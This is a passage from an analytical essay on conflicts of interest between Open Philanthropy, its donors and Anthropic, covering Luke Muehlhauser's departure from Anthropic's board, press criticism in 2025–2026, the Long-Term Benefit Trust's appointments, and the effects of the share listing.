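The critics' strongest point is that the public could not check whether the ties affected the funding. Open Philanthropy published grant amounts, which made much of Politico's reporting possible. But it left Muehlhauser's board seat off its pages on the RAND grants, and its internal disclosures and rejected proposals stayed private. Alstott asked the recipients of his licensing proposal to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND said this was because the proposal was not yet final. Venkatasubramanian told Politico that lawmakers might adopt policies without knowing about the conflicts behind them.

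The exchange under Muehlhauser's note contains a small example of the same problem. Commenters asked whether Good Ventures was unwilling to fund conservative policy groups, and Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. He said that other donors were available and that the real shortage was of promising groups. The preference has no obvious connection with Anthropic, but it shows that a donor's wishes could narrow the range of grants while applicants had to guess at the limits.

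None of this proves that the grants were biased. It means that Open Philanthropy's assurances rested largely on trust, even where they were correct.

### The criticism in 2025 and 2026

The critics in Politico's coverage had mostly worried that the focus on catastrophe would distract Congress from present harms. By 2025 the loudest critics wanted less regulation. That October the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to control.

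The following month Robert Schmad of the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, published two investigations of groups funded by Open Philanthropy. The first, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, linked Horizon fellows to work on export controls for advanced chips. One fellow had served in the office of Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for such chips. Banks's office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Horizon said that host offices directed the fellows' work, and the Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The article also repeated Stretton's remark from two years earlier that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", although a charity, not AI companies, paid the fellows'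 salaries.

Schmad's other article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, was about the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays reporters to work in newsrooms. The Examiner found that Tarbell's fellows often wrote about AI's dangers. Tarbell said that neither it nor its donors controlled coverage. Newsrooms might also cover chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes and cheating without a donor's encouragement. In one case, NBC News told readers that a group in a fellow's story had helped fund Tarbell, roughly the kind of disclosure Skaggs had asked for.

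The Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) covers Matheny's time in the White House. Matheny hired Ben Buchanan from CSET, and Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep those limits. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz complained that such arrangements let AI companies shape policy from the inside, and he named Moskovitz.

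The timing gives this argument little support, because Anthropic's letter came after the policy. The government also reimbursed Georgetown each month for Buchanan's salary. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Washington Examiner also noted that donors often support people who already agree with them, which is the same shared-outlook explanation.

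These reports tend to treat Open Philanthropy, its donors and its grantees as one actor. Schmad described Moskovitz as running Open Philanthropy, and by September 2026 the Examiner was referring to "allies" of Anthropic, in Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026). There is some basis for grouping the donors with the grantmaker, since Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and Moskovitz and Tuna co-founded Open Philanthropy, which advises it. Including every grantee is much harder to justify.

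The campaign group Bull Moose Project went furthest. Its report, *The $43 Billion Machine*, combined Coefficient Giving's grants, Moskovitz's political donations and the work of nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety. The New York Post cited the report's figures of $5.9 billion already spent and $37.8 billion pledged, in a passage that the blog Pixel Envy called deceptive. The $37.8 billion matches Transformer's estimate of what the pledges by Anthropic's co-founders would be worth. If that is where the figure came from, most of the $43 billion is money that the founders have not yet given away and may give to any charity. Coefficient Giving's past grants went mainly to causes other than AI.

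Some of the supposed allies were by then opposing each other. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety joined a public statement condemning Anthropic for racing to build AI that improves itself. The same month, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies, and that the people around Anthropic were too compromised to demand enough regulation. Sacks, by contrast, thought those people wanted too much regulation.

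## The dispute over leaving the board

Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in May 2024, seven months after Politico listed his seat among Open Philanthropy's ties to the company. Anthropic and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave different reasons for his departure.

### Two explanations

Anthropic mentioned the departure in one sentence of an announcement about a new director, Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent. It said Muehlhauser had decided to step down "to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy". On its own, this sounds as if he left because he didn't have time for both roles.

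The following month, Mowshowitz gave a more specific reason in his weekly newsletter, *AI #69*. He wrote that Muehlhauser had said he resigned because the seat conflicted with his work at Open Philanthropy and its policy advocacy. Mowshowitz paraphrased Muehlhauser in one sentence, without quoting him, and did not specify which grants or policies Muehlhauser had in mind or whether anyone had asked him to leave.

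The two reasons are compatible, since someone who gives up a seat because it interferes with his job is also leaving to focus on that job. If Muehlhauser was only short of time, his departure is no evidence about how well Open Philanthropy was managing the conflict. But if he left because of the conflict, he or someone else had probably decided that disclosure, independent review and recusal were not enough or were too burdensome.

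The timing slightly favours the second reading. The right to fill Muehlhauser's seat was due to pass to the Long-Term Benefit Trust in July 2024, so if he had only wanted to free up time, he could have waited about two months. Two other changes at Open Philanthropy also fit that reading. It had published the summary of its conflict of interest policy by the end of April, and Karnofsky left its staff at around the same time. However, no public evidence connects these changes with Muehlhauser's decision.

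### The case for leaving

Muehlhauser could end his conflict of interest only by giving up one of the two posts, because recusing himself from every affected grant would have kept him from doing much of his job.

The problem was also becoming more practical in June 2024, as California's legislators amended SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Anthropic's directors might have had to discuss the company's response to such a bill while Muehlhauser's team at Open Philanthropy considered grants to people working on it. Either organisation could reasonably have wanted to keep its plans from the other.

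His grantees also stood to gain from his leaving the board. While he was a director, an opponent could dismiss a think tank's proposal by pointing out that an Anthropic director had recommended its funding. His departure weakened that argument for later grants, but not for those he had recommended while on the board.

### The case for staying

Mowshowitz saw no conflict. He wrote that something might be "very wrong at Anthropic" if a director could not advocate strong regulation, or if people there thought doing so looked bad. He acknowledged that there might be a fuller story that was not public, but thought outsiders should be sceptical of it.

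This objection depends on Anthropic having punished Muehlhauser for his opinions, but he remained a director for a year after publicly supporting licensing in April 2023. His divided duty was the harder problem, and he would have had it even if the company had welcomed every proposed rule.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post thought the conflict looked manageable. The commenter had the impression that Open Philanthropy funded little direct policy work, and that Anthropic supported most of the work it did fund, such as research on testing AI models and campaigns to increase funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The commenter also saw no change in Open Philanthropy's approach to policy when Muehlhauser left the board.

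If that impression was right, his two duties seldom clashed, and he could have withdrawn from the few difficult grants without giving up much. But a grantmaker biased towards Anthropic would also fund mostly work that Anthropic supported, so a critic could use the same facts to argue the opposite. The impression also fits badly with the grants to RAND, whose president recommended licensing.

Mowshowitz also argued that Muehlhauser had probably kept the wrong job. He acknowledged that most directors work very part-time but thought Anthropic's board mattered more. The commenter agreed, partly because the work of Open Philanthropy's governance team had not been impressive, and partly because Open Philanthropy could easily have found a replacement with similar beliefs.

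The board seat could also have gone to someone else who worried about AI catastrophes but did not make policy grants, and so would not have had the same conflict. Another commenter wished this had happened, but accepted that Open Philanthropy probably wanted some distance from Anthropic. This seems a better complaint than the one about Muehlhauser's choice of job, because it doesn't require him to keep both posts or give up grantmaking.

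### What one vote could do

If the four-member board decided by simple majority, a motion needed three votes, so Muehlhauser and Razavi could block the Amodei siblings but not outvote them. Kreps's arrival would have made a board of five, on which Muehlhauser, Razavi and Kreps could together have outvoted the siblings. But Muehlhauser left just as his vote was about to matter more, and the board stayed at four members.

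However, he could count on that vote only until July, after which the trustees would decide whether he stayed. Two trustees who knew AI safety and policy well had recently resigned, which gave the others a reason to keep him. But one of the two, Jason Matheny, had left over a similar conflict, so they might also hesitate. Leaving therefore meant giving up about two certain months on the board and whatever chance he had of reappointment.

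A board can also have less power in practice than on paper. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalled that OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried argues that they achieved the opposite of what they intended. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, reported that Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement because a supermajority of investors can end the Trust and remove the directors it appointed. Fried expects this threat to make the Trust's directors cautious.

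That limits how much a safety-minded director could have forced on Anthropic. It limits persuasion less, and persuasion may have been most of Muehlhauser's influence. Daniela Amodei thanked him for his guidance, but this is weak evidence because companies tend to be polite about departing directors.

### Who took the seat

Because the board still had four members, some observers assumed that Kreps had replaced Muehlhauser. Anthropic presented the two changes as separate, and the planned schedule supports this. The Trust was already entitled to elect one director, and Kreps took that seat, while Muehlhauser's stayed empty.

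The Trust's next announced appointment was Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, in May 2025. Anthropic did not say which seat he filled. If the board still had five seats, Muehlhauser's was the only vacant one, so Hastings probably took it. In that case, the Trust left the seat empty for about ten months after gaining the right to fill it.

The board later grew to seven. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and deputy chief of staff in the Trump White House, joined in February 2026. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, followed in April, when Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors had become a majority. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong user loops (2026) identified them as Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, inferring by elimination that the Trust had chosen Liddell.

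The Trust's majority lasted about a month, until Kreps stepped down in May and left three directors appointed by the Trust and three elected by stockholders. The seat was still vacant on 7 October, so for more than four months the Trust did not have the board majority it was entitled to. According to loops, the chief executive breaks a tied vote unless he has a conflict of interest in the matter, so Dario Amodei could have settled a split between the two groups during that time.

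Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) interprets the final prospectus as letting the Trust elect four of the seven directors, a right it had held since February. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote in which the founders hold a majority.

None of the four people the Trust put on the board had made a career in AI safety, and most of the trustees came from other fields too. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the trustees in October 2026 as Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security. Mowshowitz called the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

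This supports the critics' view that Anthropic's board lost something when Muehlhauser left. It is weaker evidence that he should have stayed, because from July 2024 the trustees could have chosen someone like him but didn't.

### Three other separations

Karnofsky had faced a more serious version of the problem at OpenAI. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that he sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 until 2021 and left citing a potential conflict because his wife had helped launch Anthropic. Recusal would hardly have worked, since almost any important decision at OpenAI could help or hurt Anthropic.

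Open Philanthropy had expected most of the benefit of its $30 million grant to come from the partnership, so it lost a lot by leaving the board. One commenter later argued that losing the seat destroyed the value of the deal. But Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined OpenAI's board that year, and one writer speculated that Karnofsky had recommended her. If so, he still had a chance to influence who came next. There is no sign that Muehlhauser had a similar chance.

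Matheny's departure from the Trust in December 2023, over a conflict with RAND's policy work, is more like Muehlhauser's. As a trustee, Matheny helped choose directors but did not run the company, so he was further from its decisions than Muehlhauser was. If Matheny's conflict was serious enough for him to leave, it is hard to call Muehlhauser's departure an overreaction.

Paul Christiano, another trustee, resigned in April 2024 to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In about six months, Anthropic's board and Trust had lost three people with expertise in AI safety or policy, all of whom had policy work elsewhere. This may help explain why the Trust later turned to business executives, since people who know AI policy well often have jobs that conflict with overseeing an AI company.

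In 2024 Karnofsky made the opposite choice from Muehlhauser and left his job at Open Philanthropy while his tie to Anthropic continued. He became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. By then he was no longer much involved in grantmaking, and partly because of his marriage, he wanted to end the confusion about whether he still influenced grants. But he stayed on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for the time being, so he still helped oversee the organisation.

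A commenter objected that the conflict was more alarming if Karnofsky was going to influence national policy. He replied that his wife had no immediate plan to sell or donate all her Anthropic shares, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights. He also thought selling would make little difference, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to Anthropic's president. He believed nearly everything he advocated would lower the shares' value, if it affected it at all.

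Muehlhauser's separation from Anthropic was more complete than Karnofsky's in one respect, because a director can resign and then owe the company only confidentiality, whereas Karnofsky's main tie to Anthropic was his marriage.

### The people who moved to Anthropic

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, eight months after Muehlhauser left its board. Anthropic did not announce his hiring. Mathews and Goldman found that he was a "member of the technical staff" who reported to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and worked on safety planning for highly advanced AI. If he was still on Open Philanthropy's board then, an Anthropic employee was helping to oversee the funder, the reverse of Muehlhauser's old position.

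Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. He had led research rather than policy grantmaking, and he left before starting at Anthropic, so he never owed a duty to both at once. His move raises a different concern, that people at a funder may be lenient toward a company they hope to work for. Muehlhauser's resignation from the board could not have prevented that.

Carlsmith himself worried that Anthropic shares might make him less willing to harm the company's commercial success, and he planned to keep his finances secure enough that he could afford to leave or see the shares lose value. He had agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. He acknowledged that social pressure could still affect what he said, and that so many safety-minded people joining one company might make them less willing to criticise it.

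### Moskovitz's shares

Moskovitz, an investor in Anthropic, had also served as an observer on its board, according to a New York Times article from the day of the share listing, which Jacobine (2026) quotes in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. An observer attends meetings but cannot vote. The article does not give the dates, so it is unclear whether he and Muehlhauser attended the same meetings or whether he stayed on after Muehlhauser left.

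In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit. By November 2026 the stake would have been worth billions of dollars. Mike Levine, who had answered Politico's questions for Open Philanthropy in 2023, now spoke for the couple. He said they made the transfer so that they would not personally profit from selling the shares, but he declined to name the nonprofit.

The transfer goes further than Moskovitz's 2023 pledge to give away the returns, because the couple no longer own the shares and cannot simply change their minds. It removes most of the reason to suspect that he wants Anthropic to succeed to increase his own wealth.

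But it does not remove a philanthropy's interest in its own budget. Suppose the nonprofit holds $3 billion of Anthropic shares and spends the proceeds on grants that Coefficient Giving recommends. If a strict new law cut the share price by 10%, the nonprofit would lose $300 million, about half of Good Ventures' annual giving on Open Philanthropy's advice as of 2024. Grantmakers who supported the law would be shrinking their own future budget. Because the nonprofit's name is secret, outsiders cannot check whether Coefficient Giving advises it, who votes its shares, or whether it plans to sell them.

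On the day of the listing, Moskovitz told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Owning shares did not stop him from saying this, even though it could have lowered their price. But his statement doesn't show how Coefficient Giving judges individual grants.

### What the share listing revealed

The listing also made Karnofsky's conflict easier to measure. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the listing valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and that the co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares was worth $112 billion. Their total holdings were therefore worth about $140 billion. If the seven founders held equal amounts, Daniela Amodei's shares would be worth about $20 billion, and she would have about $4 billion left after fulfilling the pledge.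 Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that Anthropic's filing calls the pledge voluntary and revocable.

The new share structure also weakens one of the reasons Karnofsky gave in 2024 for his wife, Daniela Amodei, to keep her shares, which was that they carried voting rights. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' 50.1% of the general vote now comes from a single share with no claim on profits, held by a company of theirs. Amodei, who also chairs Anthropic's board, is a member of that company. Unless her membership depends on owning other shares, she could give away much of her fortune and keep most of her influence. The change does not affect Karnofsky's other point, that he would still be married to Anthropic's president.
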